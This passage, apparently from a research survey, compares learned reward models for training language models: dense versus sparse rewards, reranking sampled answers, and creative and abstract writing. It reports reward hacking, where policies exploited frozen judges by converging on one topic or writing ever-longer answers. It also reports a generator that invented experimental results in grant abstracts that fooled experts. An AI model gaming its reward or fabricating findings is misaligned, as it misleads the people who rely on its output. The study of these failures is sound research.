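Dense rewards are supposed to show the policy which step went wrong. R-AIRL's policy update discards this information because it averages the scores over the whole text and gives every token the same advantage. Suppose a discriminator scores each token +2 until the first mistake and −2 from then on. A 100-token solution that goes wrong at token 80 averages 1.16, while a perfect one averages 2. A sparse reward would give the two solutions −2 and 2. The gap is smaller with the dense reward, so errors in the individual scores can hide it more easily.

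Its labels are also noisier, because every token in a failed solution counts as bad, including the correct steps before the mistake, which may look exactly like steps in a successful solution. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the failures to tokens the discriminator misclassified, and they saw learned rewards rise during training while accuracy did not. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% with the dense reward, far below its score with SFT.

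Dense rewards were more useful for finding mistakes than for training. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into a correct GSM8K solution, the largest drop in the dense reward came within seven tokens of the error 55% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. That was 24 to 48 percentage points above chance. However, the corrupted training copies contained the same kinds of errors, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

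### Using the reward after training

Fanconi and colleagues also used the learned reward to rank answers to new questions, which a checker can't do without the right answers. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest reward, which beat a random choice in 26 of 27 cases. The failed dense policy on GSM8K gained the most, 17 points, but still reached only 55.7%.

Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, needs no learned reward and works about as well as using one when there are many samples. For the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, choosing from 16 solutions by the sparse reward added 11.3 points, a majority vote added 15.6, and a vote weighted by the reward added 16.4. With only two solutions, the reward added 6.0 points and the majority vote added 0.3. The reward is therefore most useful when only a few solutions can be sampled.

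The learned rewards also transferred to other models and subjects. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned with Llama and Qwen3 on each of the three datasets to choose among Qwen2.5's answers on all three, and accuracy rose in all 18 combinations. This is good evidence that the rewards capture something general about sound reasoning, but choosing among 16 finished answers is a much easier test than retraining a policy on the frozen reward.

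After training, Cai and colleagues also used their critic to run a knockout tournament between 16 of the policy's answers, which raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. A majority vote would have been a useful comparison there as well.

### Writing without a right answer

Learned rewards have more to offer in writing, where there is no true checker. Damani and colleagues trained an 8B model to write stories, using a language model's preferences in place of a checker. The hybrid raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the preferences alone did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human ones. The hybrid's stories stayed much closer to the human mix. To get this result, Damani and colleagues had to give the discriminator short descriptions of each story instead of the full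 text. With the full text, it relied heavily on length, and story lengths swung up and down during training.

Poems from RARO's 7B model beat the human poem in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, against 5.9% for SFT, though RARO's rewards oscillated during training.

Bou and colleagues asked an 8B model to write research abstracts without naming a subject, while all the reference abstracts were biomedical. The model trained with a 14B judge learned to write biomedical abstracts, and its output stayed varied. For comparison, they used a frozen commercial model as the judge, told it that the real abstracts were biomedical, and showed it a real abstract beside each generated one. By the end of training, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, and the frozen judge kept rewarding them. GAD's student model had similarly exploited a frozen discriminator by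 writing longer and longer answers.

Their last experiment used titles of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. A 32B generator, trained with a 235B judge, wrote an abstract for each title, and evaluators tried to tell it from the real one. Five language models mistook the generated abstract for the real one 35% of the time on average, compared with 4% after SFT. Biomedical experts were fooled 55% of the time, up from 44% before RAL training, but this gain is uncertain because the margin of error is about 9 points.

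A convincing grant abstract usually reports preliminary results, but the generator was given only a title, so it invented them. One abstract claimed that a kidney treatment had worked better in mice than a leading drug candidate, and it fooled all five language models and most of the experts who read it. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge, so the judge can penalise claims the results don't support.
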